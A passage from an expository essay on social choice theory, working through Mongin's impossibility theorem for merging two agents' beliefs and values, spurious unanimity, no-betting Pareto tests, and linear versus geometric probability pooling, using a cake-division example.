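where $p_A(s)$ is Alice's probability for the state, and likewise for the others. An act that gives $x$ in every state leads to a simpler equation, because each agent's probabilities sum to one:

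$$U_0(x) = a\,U_A(x) + b\,U_B(x).$$

Substituting this expression for $U_0(x)$ into the previous equation and collecting terms gives

$$a\,[p_0(s) - p_A(s)]\,U_A(x) + b\,[p_0(s) - p_B(s)]\,U_B(x) = 0$$

for every outcome and every state. Let $x$ be the whole cake going to Alice. Bob's utility is then 0, so the second term disappears and $a\,[p_0(s) - p_A(s)]$ must be 0. If the whole cake goes to Bob instead, $b\,[p_0(s) - p_B(s)]$ must be 0. The same holds outside the cake example. If either coefficient were not zero, the equation would make one member's utility a fixed multiple of the other's, or make it constant, and the assumptions exclude both.

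So if $a$ is not zero, the joint agent has Alice's probabilities in every state, and if $b$ is not zero, it has Bob's. Their probabilities differ, so one of the weights must be zero. They can't both be zero, because the joint agent would then be indifferent between all options. If $b$ is zero, the joint agent has Alice's probabilities and its utility function is $a\,U_A$. This makes Alice an overall dictator if $a$ is positive and an inverse one if $a$ is negative.

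Weak Pareto excludes the negative case, an inverse dictatorship. We can always construct a pair of options that Alice and Bob rank the same way: both prefer a coin toss between a change that benefits only Alice and a change that benefits only Bob to no change at all. An inverse dictatorship would rank them the opposite way. Strong Pareto fails because it needs both weights to be positive, which we have just ruled out. Strict Pareto is equivalent to strong Pareto when such a pair exists, so it fails too.

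Mongin's 1993 working version of the Savage paper describes the joint agent's problem as overdetermined. The agent's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, its utilities a weighted sum of their utilities, and its expected utility a weighted sum of their expected utilities. But the product of the first two sums generally includes terms that multiply one member's probabilities by another's utilities, and the third sum cannot contain such terms.

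### When the members differ in only one respect

If Alice and Bob have the same probabilities, the two bracketed terms in the last equation can both be zero, and we are back to Harsanyi's theorem.

Compromise is possible again if the agents have the same utilities but different probabilities. Suppose both want only for a neighbour to have the cake, but they still disagree about its colour. The joint agent can adopt their common utility function and a linear pool of their probabilities, such as 50% for red. Its expected utility is then an average of the members' expected utilities, so it satisfies strong Pareto. Two agents can therefore compromise on values when they share beliefs, or on beliefs when they share values, but by the theorem they cannot compromise on both at once.

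Opposite utilities explain why the theorem needs at least three outcomes. Suppose the robot can neither cut the cake nor throw it away, so the only outcomes are that Alice gets it or Bob does. With two outcomes, only the order in which an agent ranks them matters. Any two agents who aren't indifferent therefore have either the same values or opposite ones, so the assumption about affine transforms cannot hold.

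Some joint agents satisfy strong Pareto in this case, but they are unattractive. If we give Alice's expected utility ten times the weight of Bob's, the joint agent behaves as if it wanted Alice to have the cake and were about 99% sure that the cake is red. Alice is a utility dictator, and Bob's only influence is to distort the joint agent's belief, making it more extreme than either member's. This result requires one member to have at least nine times the other's weight. With more equal weights, the joint agent wants Alice to have the cake if it is red and Bob to have it if it is green, so its utility depends on the state.

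### Larger groups and smaller disagreements

With three or more members, Mongin needs a stronger assumption than that they differ from one another. If no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', there is a utility dictator. The corresponding assumption about utilities yields a probability dictator. Under both assumptions, the same person is both dictators. Without them, real compromises may exist.

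We can construct an exception by adding two people to the group. One shares Alice's beliefs but wants Bob to have the cake, and the other shares Bob's beliefs but wants Alice to have it. The four terms in the formula for the averaged joint agent are now the expected utilities of four actual members, each with a weight of 1/4, so simple averaging satisfies strong Pareto. The averaged agent still rejects the bet on the cake's colour, but the bet no longer has unanimous support, because it is worth 3 to each newcomer and the split is worth 20. These exceptions don't help Alice and Bob, because a group of two can't include the extra members.

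The theorem applies to disagreements of any size. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is 51% and Bob thinks it is 49%. Each values the bet at 15.3 and a coin toss for the whole cake at 15. The averaged joint agent values both at 15, so it is indifferent and still violates weak Pareto. But if it chooses the toss, each member loses only 0.3 by their own estimate, compared with 7 when it chooses the split over the bet in the original example. When beliefs are close, a joint agent that violates weak Pareto may do little harm in choices like this one.

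### What if utility may depend on the state?

The proof assumed that the joint agent's utility function is the same in every state. Without that assumption, the clash disappears, because the joint agent can maximise the ex ante weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities. Mongin shows that such a sum with positive weights satisfies every Pareto condition, whatever the members believe and value, and that strong Pareto allows no other solution. With equal weights, the joint agent values the bet at 27 and the split at 20, so it accepts the bet.

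We can write its evaluation of an act as one number for what happens if the cake is red plus another for what happens if it is green:

| Outcome | If red | If green |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Even split | 10 | 10 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 1.5 | 13.5 |

This joint agent prefers that Alice get the cake if it is red and that Bob get it if it is green, even though neither of them cares about its colour.

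We also cannot tell what the joint agent believes about the colour, for the same reason that Carol's choices could not reveal her probabilities. Its choices are the same whether it gives red a probability of 50% and Alice having a red cake a utility of 27, or a probability of 90% and a utility of 15, as long as we adjust the other utilities to match. The convention that utilities are the same in each state fixes Alice's and Bob's probabilities, but it cannot apply to a joint agent that ranks outcomes differently in the two states. In Mongin's words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

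How much this matters depends on what the joint agent is for. If it only has to divide a cake, its choices are fine and nobody needs to know its beliefs. But Mongin's insurer may want his summary of the experts to include a probability that customers will make claims.

*State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, explains why that convention is questionable: the probabilities it produces are unique only once we choose what counts as the same outcome in different states. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If we treat a dollar as the constant prize, she thinks the two cases are equally likely. If we treat a euro as constant, the same preferences make the second case twice as likely, because a euro is worth twice as much to her there. Changing the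 constant prize doesn't resolve the disagreement between the joint agent's members, however. Switching from dollars to euros multiplies both members' odds by the same factor, so if their odds differ in one currency, they also differ in the other.

### Recovering the beliefs brings back the clash

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to identify an agent's probabilities while keeping its utility state-dependent. Besides asking the agent to rank acts, we ask how it would rank them if it had different probabilities that we specify.

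The method can distinguish Alice from Carol, who thinks the colours are equally likely but makes the same choices as Alice because she prefers red cakes. If we ask them both to suppose that the colours are equally likely, Carol's answers stay the same. Alice, who valued a whole cake if it is red at 27 and a whole cake if it is green at 3, now values both at 15. From this change, we can infer that Alice actually thinks red is nine times as likely as green.

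The joint agent in the table must answer the same question, and the Pareto condition applies to the hypothetical answers too. When everyone assumes equal odds, the members don't disagree about the facts, so the joint agent must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities in each state. Neither member's utility depends on colour, so the joint agent's cannot either. This rules out its preference for giving red cakes to Alice, and the original proof applies again.

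*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* uses a variant of this method and finds that compromise between two agents is again impossible in general. Mongin's corresponding result applies to each state separately and allows the members' utilities to depend on the state. Under the weaker Pareto conditions, the joint agent must either match one member's probability for a given state or have the same utilities in that state as both members. If strict Pareto holds and the members share at least one strict preference, all three agents must either assign the same probability to each state or have the same utilities in it.

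This result is less sweeping than the original theorem, because the joint agent might copy Alice's probability in one state and share everyone's utilities in another. It also relies on an odd kind of evidence, which is what people would prefer if they had beliefs they don't have. Mongin concedes that people may see no sense in that question. He uses the method because the alternatives he knows of solve only part of the problem, have the same difficulty, or depart further from standard theory.

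### What if the joint agent is less than fully Bayesian?

Another suggestion is to relax the requirement that the joint agent maximise expected utility. The joint agent could then give red a range of probabilities, from Bob's 10% to Alice's 90%, and treat the members' disagreement as its own uncertainty.

So far, this has helped less than one might expect. Zuber's impossibility result already covered joint agents that satisfy a much weaker independence condition. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers still more general preferences, including ones that respond flexibly to the members' beliefs. It gives a sufficient condition under which the Pareto principle again forces the joint agent to ignore a member.

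The members might each have a range of probabilities. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that when such members leave some options unranked, a group can take everyone's tastes into account only if their ranges share at least one probability distribution. The 2025 paper uses a different version of the Pareto principle and proves a further impossibility, which holds even when all the members have the same range.

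### What each way out gives up

The theorem derives a contradiction from several premises, so anyone who wants a joint agent for Alice and Bob must reject at least one.

- Copying one member satisfies weak Pareto but gives up strict Pareto, along with the idea that both members count.
- Merging beliefs and values separately keeps the joint agent Bayesian but gives up the ex ante Pareto condition. The joint agent will refuse some bets that both members want, and whether this is a fault depends on whether agreement for conflicting reasons deserves respect. The method also needs more information, because someone has to find out each member's probabilities and utilities and not just their rankings.
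- Limiting the ex ante condition gives up part of it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the condition only to options whose odds all the members agree on. The philosopher Isaac Levi applied it only to preferences that each member would keep after trying on the other members' probabilities.
- Adding the members' own expected utilities respects every shared preference. It gives up state-independent utility for the joint agent, and with it any probability that we could read off the joint agent's choices.
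- Allowing a range of probabilities gives up ordinary expected-utility maximisation, and the results above suggest that this is often not enough.
- Waiting for the members to agree gives up the premise that they disagree. Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs, and Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. But Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so they must have started from different priors. Metschl adds that decisions often cannot wait for the information that would settle a dispute.

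## Should agreement count when the reasons conflict?

Mongin, whose impossibility theorem makes the ex ante Pareto condition hard to keep, thinks it is the premise to reject. In a paper he wrote in 1997 and published in 2015, he argues that a shared preference has no special authority when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. The condition may still look like the last premise to give up, because Alice and Bob both want to bet on the cake's colour and nobody else has a stake in the bet.

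The members are rational in that they satisfy Savage's axioms, and they can give reasons for what they want. The problem is how one member's reasons compare with another's.

### Mongin's argument

Mongin imagines an observer, perhaps a policymaker, who ranks options on behalf of a group. He makes three claims:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The members' preferences between the options are not, taken by themselves, reasons.
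3. The observer can draw reasons only from the members' preferences and from the members' own reasons for having them.

Mongin supports the second claim by pointing out that preferring books to gymnastics doesn't entitle anyone to more public money for libraries. He doesn't see why it should when everyone happens to share that taste. A preference can also be bad for the person who has it, as when a smoker prefers not to stop. The third claim expresses the individualism behind the Pareto condition. The observer must be "non-creative" and add no beliefs or values from outside the group.

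Together, the claims imply that the observer's reasons can come only from the members' reasons. If the members want the same thing for the same reasons, the observer can adopt those reasons. But if their reasons conflict, the observer needs a rule for deciding between them, and the third claim rules out bringing one in. The observer therefore doesn't have to share the members' preference, though the argument doesn't support the opposite choice either.

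Mongin illustrates this with a bridge between two countries. L is poor and has centuries-old traditions, while its neighbour T is growing fast and has sacrificed its own traditions to do so. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques from T that they will end a way of life the group considers backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects T's businesses to ignore such a small country, so that the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no case for building it.

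Alice and Bob resemble these two groups. They both favour the bet because each wants the cake and expects to win it. Alice expects the cake to be red, while Bob expects it to be green. Whatever probability of red they agreed on, at least one of them would no longer prefer the bet to an even split.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, any difference in probabilities produces infinitely many of them, provided that the members also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is 90% and Bob thinks it is 60%, so both expect a red cake. We can add a spinner that both agree stops in a marked zone two times in three, whatever the cake's colour. The event "the cake is red and the spinner stops in the zone" then has a probability of 60% for Alice and 40% for Bob. Both would rather give the cake to Alice if this event happens and to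 Bob if it doesn't than do the reverse.

Mongin applies the argument even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will destroy L's traditions and make life easier for its poor. The "cynics" welcome the end of the traditions and would rather the poor gained nothing. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor and regret losing the traditions. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes matters more. According to Mongin, the observer has no more reason to endorse this agreement than the original one.

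This argument seems to prove too much. When Alice trades a banana for Bob's apple, each would rather get the other's fruit without giving up their own. Their reasons conflict just as the cynics' and sentimentalists' do, but it would be strange to conclude that an observer has no reason to favour the trade. Both gain from it, and any sum of their utilities with positive weights goes up, so the observer doesn't need to decide whose reasons are better. In the cake bet, however, there is no probability for red at which both members gain. The argument is therefore much stronger against agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs than against agreement that depends on conflicting values alone.

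### When two people agree even on a probability

One possible repair to the Pareto condition is to apply it only when the members agree on the probability and utility rankings behind their shared preference. Mongin shows that this restriction would block the proof of his impossibility theorem, but he argues that this kind of agreement can also mislead an observer.

His example is an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer, who sees neither ball, asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one). Everyone knows how the experiment works and what the urn contains.

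Suppose two people each privately draw a ball, with a 10% chance of drawing white, and report the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who draws white reports 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who draws black reports 90%. If both report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white and be certain that the total is even, although both people considered that unlikely. A linear pool of their probabilities would give 10%.

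Suppose both people want a neighbour to have a cake, and the observer can award it either if the total is odd or if it is even. Both people have drawn white balls, so both prefer "odd". They also have the same values and assign the same probability to "odd", yet the observer should choose "even".

The example works only because each person has private information, which the observer can infer from their answers. If they hear each other's answers, each realises that the other drew a white ball, and both become certain that the total is even. Mongin connects this to Aumann's proof about people with a common prior.

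Alice and Bob have already heard each other's probabilities and have not changed their minds, so a joint agent can't use the urn example to overrule them. But the example matters for a joint agent whose members have not talked. Mongin's insurer, for instance, should let the experts talk before it gives their agreement any weight.

### Tests for bets

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) look for a way to exclude bets without excluding other trades. They compare two markets. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One person values an apple as much as two bananas, and the other values a banana as much as two apples. In the second, two people each have a dollar and don't mind risk. One person thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. The same equations describe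 both markets, and everyone wants to trade in both. But the two oil forecasts can't both be right, whereas tastes in fruit can't be mistaken.

Banning all trade between people with different beliefs would go too far. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is 30%. He puts up $1 million in return for half the profit. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) calculate in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that Barry gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so the deal is good for him at any probability above about 18%. It is good for Agnes at any probability above zero, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any probability above about 18%.

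Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition. An option $f$ *no-betting-Pareto dominates* $g$ if everyone affected by the choice strictly prefers $f$ by their own beliefs, and there is a single probability distribution, which nobody has to hold, under which all of them would strictly prefer $f$.

Let $q$ be a probability that the cake is red. Alice prefers the bet to the split if $30q > 20$, or $q > 2/3$. Bob prefers it if $30(1-q) > 20$, or $q < 1/3$. No value of $q$ satisfies both, so the bet fails the test. Gilboa and colleagues prove that such bets always fail the test when people who like more of a single good and don't enjoy risk start from a riskless position and only bet existing resources against each other.

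They also prove that we can state the same test without probabilities. An option passes if, for every weighted average of the affected members' utilities, the average is higher than under the alternative in at least one state. With equal weights, the cake bet's average is below the split's in either colour, so the bet fails. The shared choice of Raiffa's two people fails in the same way.

The joint agent may still take the colour into account when doing so helps both members under some shared view of the facts. If the only alternative were throwing the cake away, the bet would pass, because both members would gain at any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1.

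One objection is that the common probability can be one that every member rejects. Gilboa and colleagues give a three-state example in which two people both prefer to trade, but a common probability can support that preference only if state 2 is more likely than state 3. Both people think state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, yet the trade still passes. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that once we admit that one person's beliefs may be wrong, we can't rule out that everyone's are.

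In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) take the members' beliefs more seriously when deciding which probabilities to consider. Their main example is a $100 bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz thought there was a 0.9 probability that it was natural down, and Wilson thought the probability was 0.1. They knew that they would have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet and that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35. Whoever was right, the bet would move $100 from one of them to the other and destroy a $50 pillow.

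The *belief-neutral* criterion uses every weighted average of the members' probabilities. In one version, we choose weights for the members' utilities and add them up. An option is worse than another if its expected total is lower under every one of those averages. The table applies this to the cake bet with equal weights.

| Probabilities used | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's (90% red) | 27 | 3 | 30 |
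| An even chance | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Bob's (10% red) | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The even split gives a total of 40 whatever the colour, so the bet is worse by this criterion. Alice expects to gain 7 by betting instead of splitting, and expects Bob to lose 17. Bob expects the reverse. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such a loss an externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on another, although one of the three disagrees with this use of the word, according to a footnote.

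The verdict depends on the weights, which nobody has yet justified. It holds as long as Alice's weight is between about 0.29 and 0.71. If her weight is 0.8, the bet is worth 22.2 under her probabilities and 7.8 under Bob's, compared with 20 for the split, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

Another version avoids choosing weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for each probability considered, some alternative would make at least one member better off and neither worse off. At Alice's 90%, a lottery that gives her the whole cake with probability 0.8 and otherwise splits it is worth 28 to her and 4 to Bob, while the bet is worth 27 and 3. Some lottery also beats the bet at every other probability between 10% and 90%, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

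However, Bob would reject that lottery, because the bet is worth 27 by his probabilities. The alternatives change with the probability, but there is none that Alice and Bob would both choose over the bet. The no-betting test is more cautious. It doesn't rule out the bet, and only implies that unanimity isn't enough to rank the bet above the split. Mongin's argument supports the same conclusion and nothing stronger.

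Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner is sure some members' beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They mostly set aside disagreements that come from different priors, like Alice and Bob's. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) also studies a planner who worries that the members' beliefs are distorted. Anyone who thinks Alice and Bob both formed their beliefs reasonably would need another argument for rejecting their bet.

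### In defence of the bet

Both tests require separating what people believe from what they value, which may be impossible. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject attempts to weaken the ex ante Pareto condition and then combine beliefs and utilities separately. They do so partly because a person's utility may depend on the state of the world, which obscures people's beliefs and makes it unclear which utilities the group should combine.

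Carol makes the same choices as Alice but has different beliefs. We can give Bob a similar double, Dan, who agrees with Carol that the colours are equally likely but values green cakes as much as she values red ones. Carol and Dan each value the bet at 27 and the split at 20, so the bet produces a total of 54 compared with 40 for the split. Their bet passes the no-betting test because they agree on the odds, and it is as harmless as trading apples for bananas. But nobody who saw only their choices could distinguish Carol and Dan from Alice and Bob, so a joint agent that refused bets on this evidence would also refuse good trades.

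We could ask people why they want to bet, as Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest for the pillow bet. This works if they can tell us and have no reason to lie. Gilboa and colleagues also think that utilities are often observable in practice, for example when a regulator sets them for pension funds. But they concede that their distinction is meaningless to someone who regards probabilities only as a way to represent choices.

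On a different defence, Alice and Bob may bet even though their beliefs conflict. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that the case for the Pareto condition is strong when the members share an interest in the outcome and weak when they share responsibility for someone else's interests.

His example is an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the probability of both happening is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each multiplies the two and gets 9%, so neither wants to invest. If the partnership instead averages their probabilities for each event, it gets 50% for each and 25% for both happening, so it invests.

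If the partners are investing for their own profit, Nehring thinks overruling them would be paternalistic. He gives two defences of their right to refuse. The "pluralist" defence is that rational people can have different priors, so disagreement alone is not evidence of a mistake. The "liberal" defence is that people have a right to make mistakes in matters that concern only themselves. Someone who accepts the liberal defence would reject Mongin's second claim, because they would respect the partners' choice whatever the reasons for it.

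Suppose the two are trustees who manage a fund for a child. They have no stake of their own, so their preferences don't matter in themselves, and their judgements serve only as information. Nehring thinks they may then be right to invest. This is odd, because either trustee acting alone should decline, and neither learns anything new when they act together. Nehring accepts this and concludes that a group can have a belief of its own that differs from its members' beliefs. But the 25% depends on how the group averages the probabilities. If it instead takes the square root of the product of the two trustees' probabilities for each event, it gets 30% for each event and 9% for both, and the trustees should decline.

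By Nehring's standard, Alice and Bob should be free to bet, because it is their cake. If they were guardians and the cake belonged to two children, they couldn't defend the bet by saying that people have a right to make their own mistakes.

### Two members with no one above them

Mongin's argument is about what an observer has reason to prefer, and Alice and Bob may not have an observer. Each has a good reason to accept the bet, and they can sign an agreement without sharing a reason. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto condition from *democratic sovereignty*, the principle that what citizens decide unanimously should be law. He grants that conflicting reasons probably cause problems for this principle too, but not enough to call it into question. If the robot only carries out what Alice and Bob have decided, it needs no reasons of its own, and Mongin's first claim doesn't apply to it.

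The argument matters again if Alice and Bob want the joint agent to have its own single probability for red. If that agent weighs both members equally and doesn't care about colour, it has no reason to prefer the bet to the split.

Members can also test a deal themselves. Gayer and colleagues imagine a father whose daughter tells him about a deal that she and her partner both want. He replies that if she is right about the odds, her partner is making a mistake, and she ought to warn him against the deal. The resulting criterion, *unanimity Pareto*, requires each member to think that the deal is good for everyone involved. This is stricter than the no-betting test. An investor might gladly fund an entrepreneur who will work 16 hours a day for three years, while thinking that her chance of success is too low to justify the work. Their deal passes the no-betting test if both would find it attractive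 given her optimistic beliefs, but it fails unanimity Pareto.

The cake bet fails too, because Alice thinks Bob is exchanging something worth 20 to him for something worth 3. But she isn't deceiving him, since Bob knows exactly what she believes and thinks she is the one who is mistaken. Whether Alice should protect him from a risk he knowingly accepted depends on how much she cares about him. If she valued his cake as much as her own, the bet would be worth 30 to her and the split 40, so she would no longer want to bet. Her utilities would then already include the concern for good faith, and the ordinary Pareto condition would not require the joint agent to accept the bet.

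If neither Alice nor Bob has such concerns, refusing the bet may achieve little. Before the robot cuts the cake, they can agree that Bob will give Alice his half if the cake is red, and she will give him hers if it is green. This is the same bet the joint agent refused. The refusal would change the outcome only if the joint agent could also forbid its members from making deals with each other.

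## What compromises remain if such agreement is set aside?

A joint agent that may refuse the bet on the cake's colour no longer has to copy Alice or Bob. Mongin's impossibility theorem assumes the Pareto condition for every pair of options. Applying the condition to fewer pairs allows other rules, which differ in which agreements still count. Most of these rules combine values as Harsanyi did, by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the main dispute is about what the joint agent should believe.

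### Counting agreement about the odds

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps the Pareto condition only for lotteries, which it defines as options where all members assign the same probability to each possible outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the joint agent must be indifferent too. This *restricted Pareto condition* doesn't apply to the bet, because Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of getting the cake and Bob thinks she has a 10% chance. The joint agent may therefore accept or refuse the bet.

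Working in Savage's theory, they prove that the condition holds exactly when there are numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $v$ such that

$$U_0 = a\,U_A + b\,U_B + c \quad\text{and}\quad p_0 = v\,p_A + (1-v)\,p_B.$$

The equation for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, which applies because the members agree on the odds of every lottery. More surprisingly, the equation for probabilities is a *linear pool* (a weighted average of the members' probabilities) if $v$ is between 0 and 1, even though the condition doesn't explicitly require averaging.

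An example with three colours shows where the average comes from. Suppose the cake may be red, green or yellow.

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Bob | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Alice and Bob disagree about the probability of every colour, but they agree about the event that the cake is green, or that it is red and a coin they both consider fair lands heads. Alice gives this event a probability of 30% + 30% = 60%, and Bob gives it 50% + 10% = 60%. So both would be equally happy to give Alice the cake if the event happens and throw it away otherwise, or to give her a 60% chance of it on a spinner. The joint agent must be indifferent too, so its probability for the event is also 60%. The only probabilities for the three colours that satisfy this are on the straight line through Alice's and Bob's, such as the midpoint of 40%, 40% and 20%.

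Gilboa and colleagues start from events to which every member gives a probability of one half, so they don't need to assume a coin or a spinner. A bet on such an event is as good for each member as the same bet against it, so the joint agent must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to all other events.

However, the condition alone doesn't require $v$ to be between 0 and 1. With only two colours, a joint agent that is 95% sure of red satisfies it with $v$ = 1.0625, although neither member is that confident. The condition also allows $v$ = 1 and $b$ = 0, which makes Alice a dictator. This is awkward for Gilboa and colleagues, who worry that impossibility theorems could give a governing party an excuse to ignore minorities. They note that stronger conditions, adapted from Harsanyi and Mongin, make the weights positive.

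Pivato and Tchouante use one such condition for beliefs. It applies to options that have the same two possible outcomes, such as an even split and a wasted cake, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If each member finds one of these options at least as good as another, so must the joint agent. Alice is indifferent between splitting the cake only if it is red and having a 90% chance of a split, and Bob prefers the 90% chance, so the joint agent's probability for red can't be above 90%. By the same argument, it can't be below 10%.

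A more serious problem is that people can agree on a probability by accident. In the urn example, both people gave "odd" a probability of 90%, so the restricted condition applies and leads to the wrong choice. Pivato and Tchouante describe a case in which two members and a planner each learn something different and become 75% sure of the same event. Any two of them could have ruled the event out by sharing what they had learned.

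People can also agree about a probability for contradictory reasons. In an example from Dietrich, everyone believes that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and told the truth. Others think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. This counts as agreement about the odds under the restricted condition, although the condition was meant to exclude agreements with this defect.

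### Pooling before and after a signal

The linear pool has a further problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose the robot has a colour sensor that beeps with probability 0.2 if the cake is red and 0.8 if it is green, and Alice and Bob both accept these figures. The joint agent gives equal weight to their original beliefs (90% and 10% for red, respectively), and then the sensor beeps.

If the joint agent pools first, it starts at 50% for red, and Bayes' rule takes it to

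$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

If the members update first, Alice goes from 90% to 69% and Bob from 10% to 3%. The average of their new probabilities is 36%. The joint agent's belief therefore depends on whether the members update before or after their probabilities are averaged, even though the information is the same.

A *geometric pool* avoids this. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the results to sum to one:

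$$p_0(s) \propto p_A(s)^w\, p_B(s)^{1-w}.$$

With equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of the two probabilities.

| | Before the beep | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Writing the probabilities as odds shows why. A beep is four times as likely from a green cake as from a red one, so Bayes' rule divides anyone's odds on red by four. Alice's odds go from 9 to 9/4, and Bob's go from 1/9 to 1/36. Their geometric pool is the square root of 9/4 × 1/36, which is 1/4, or a probability of 20%. Dividing both members' odds by four divides the pooled odds by $4^w \times 4^{1-w} = 4$, whatever the weights.

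The difference between 20% and 36% can change a decision. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the same prize, and the joint agent must choose between a ticket that wins if the cake is red and a ticket with a 30% chance of winning. If it decides in advance what to do after a beep, it chooses the 30% ticket. If it instead consults its members again after the beep and averages their answers, it chooses the red ticket. Dietrich notes that someone could manipulate such a group by delaying information.

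A bookmaker could also profit from the joint agent. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount. Before the sensor can beep, the agent is willing to sell a €20 ticket that pays €100 if the cake is red, with the sale cancelled unless the sensor beeps. It is also willing to pay €80 for a similar ticket, with the purchase cancelled if the sensor beeps. If the sensor beeps, the agent then pays €36 to buy back the ticket it sold. If there is no beep, the agent's probability that the cake is red becomes 64%, so it accepts €64 for the ticket it bought. It loses €16 either way, whatever colour the cake is.

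In Dietrich's version of the duel, whether two men fight can depend on whether the group pools their beliefs before or after updating them. The second man may have a better weapon, but both men then learn that he doesn't. Before this news, the group prefers not to fight, whether it uses a linear or a geometric pool. If it applies Bayes' rule to its linear pool, the duel becomes worth 0.08 and the group favours fighting. If it averages the men's updated beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group still prefers not to fight. With the geometric pool, the duel is worth 0.01 in either order, so the group narrowly favours fighting.

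The linear pool causes problems only for a joint agent that averages its members' beliefs again each time they update. An agent that averages them once and then updates its own probability by Bayes' rule is coherent. Its probability starts at 50% and falls to 20% when the sensor beeps, which is no longer the equally weighted average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs. Averaging their updated beliefs gives 20% only if Alice's get a weight of 0.26 and Bob's 0.74. Dietrich notes that weights that depend only on the members' current beliefs and values can't repair the linear pool in general, unless one member's beliefs get all the weight. A robot that Alice and Bob set up once could therefore use a linear pool, but a committee that meets again after each piece of news has a reason to avoid it.

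### Requiring Bayes' rule

Dietrich turns this reason into a theorem. He looks for a rule that produces a joint agent for every possible combination of the members' beliefs and meets three conditions. First, when everyone learns that some event has happened, the joint agent's new preferences must be its old ones updated by Bayes' rule. Second, small changes in the members' preferences must not make the joint agent's preferences jump. The third condition, *minimal Pareto*, requires the joint agent to be indifferent between two options if all members are indifferent *and* agree on the probability of every event. This condition doesn't apply to the Brexit example, because those voters disagree about what the advisers said.

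If the members' values are fixed, the only rules that satisfy all three conditions combine utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. If values can change too, the weights may depend on the values but still not on beliefs.

Minimal Pareto has an effect even though Alice and Bob have different beliefs, because they would have the same beliefs if both learned the exact state of the world. By Harsanyi's theorem, the joint agent's utility would then have to be a weighted sum of theirs. Learning changes probabilities but not utilities, so the joint agent must have had this utility function before they learned anything.

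The argument for geometric pooling needs at least three states, such as three colours of cake. Suppose everyone learns that the cake isn't yellow. Under Bayes' rule, nobody's ratio of red to green changes, and the joint agent's ratio can't change either. Its ratio of red to green therefore depends only on the members' ratios of red to green, and not on what they think about yellow. Dietrich shows that the same function $f$ must convert the members' ratios into the joint agent's for every pair of colours. But the ratio of red to yellow is the ratio of red to green times the ratio of green to yellow. If $x$ and $y$ are lists of the members' ratios, then

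$$f(xy) = f(x)\,f(y).$$

The only continuous functions with this property raise each member's ratio to some power and multiply the results, as a geometric pool does. The powers sum to one because, when all members have the same probabilities, minimal Pareto requires the joint agent to have them too.

The theorem fails when there are exactly two states. If the cake can only be red or green, the only event to learn is its colour, which removes all uncertainty, so a linear pool also passes. This exception doesn't apply to the sensor example if we count the beep as part of the state, because that gives four states.

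### Problems with the geometric pool

Geometric pooling depends on how we describe the states. Suppose the list distinguishes light green from dark green, although nobody cares about the shade.

| | Red | Light green | Dark green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Bob | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 9% | 41% |
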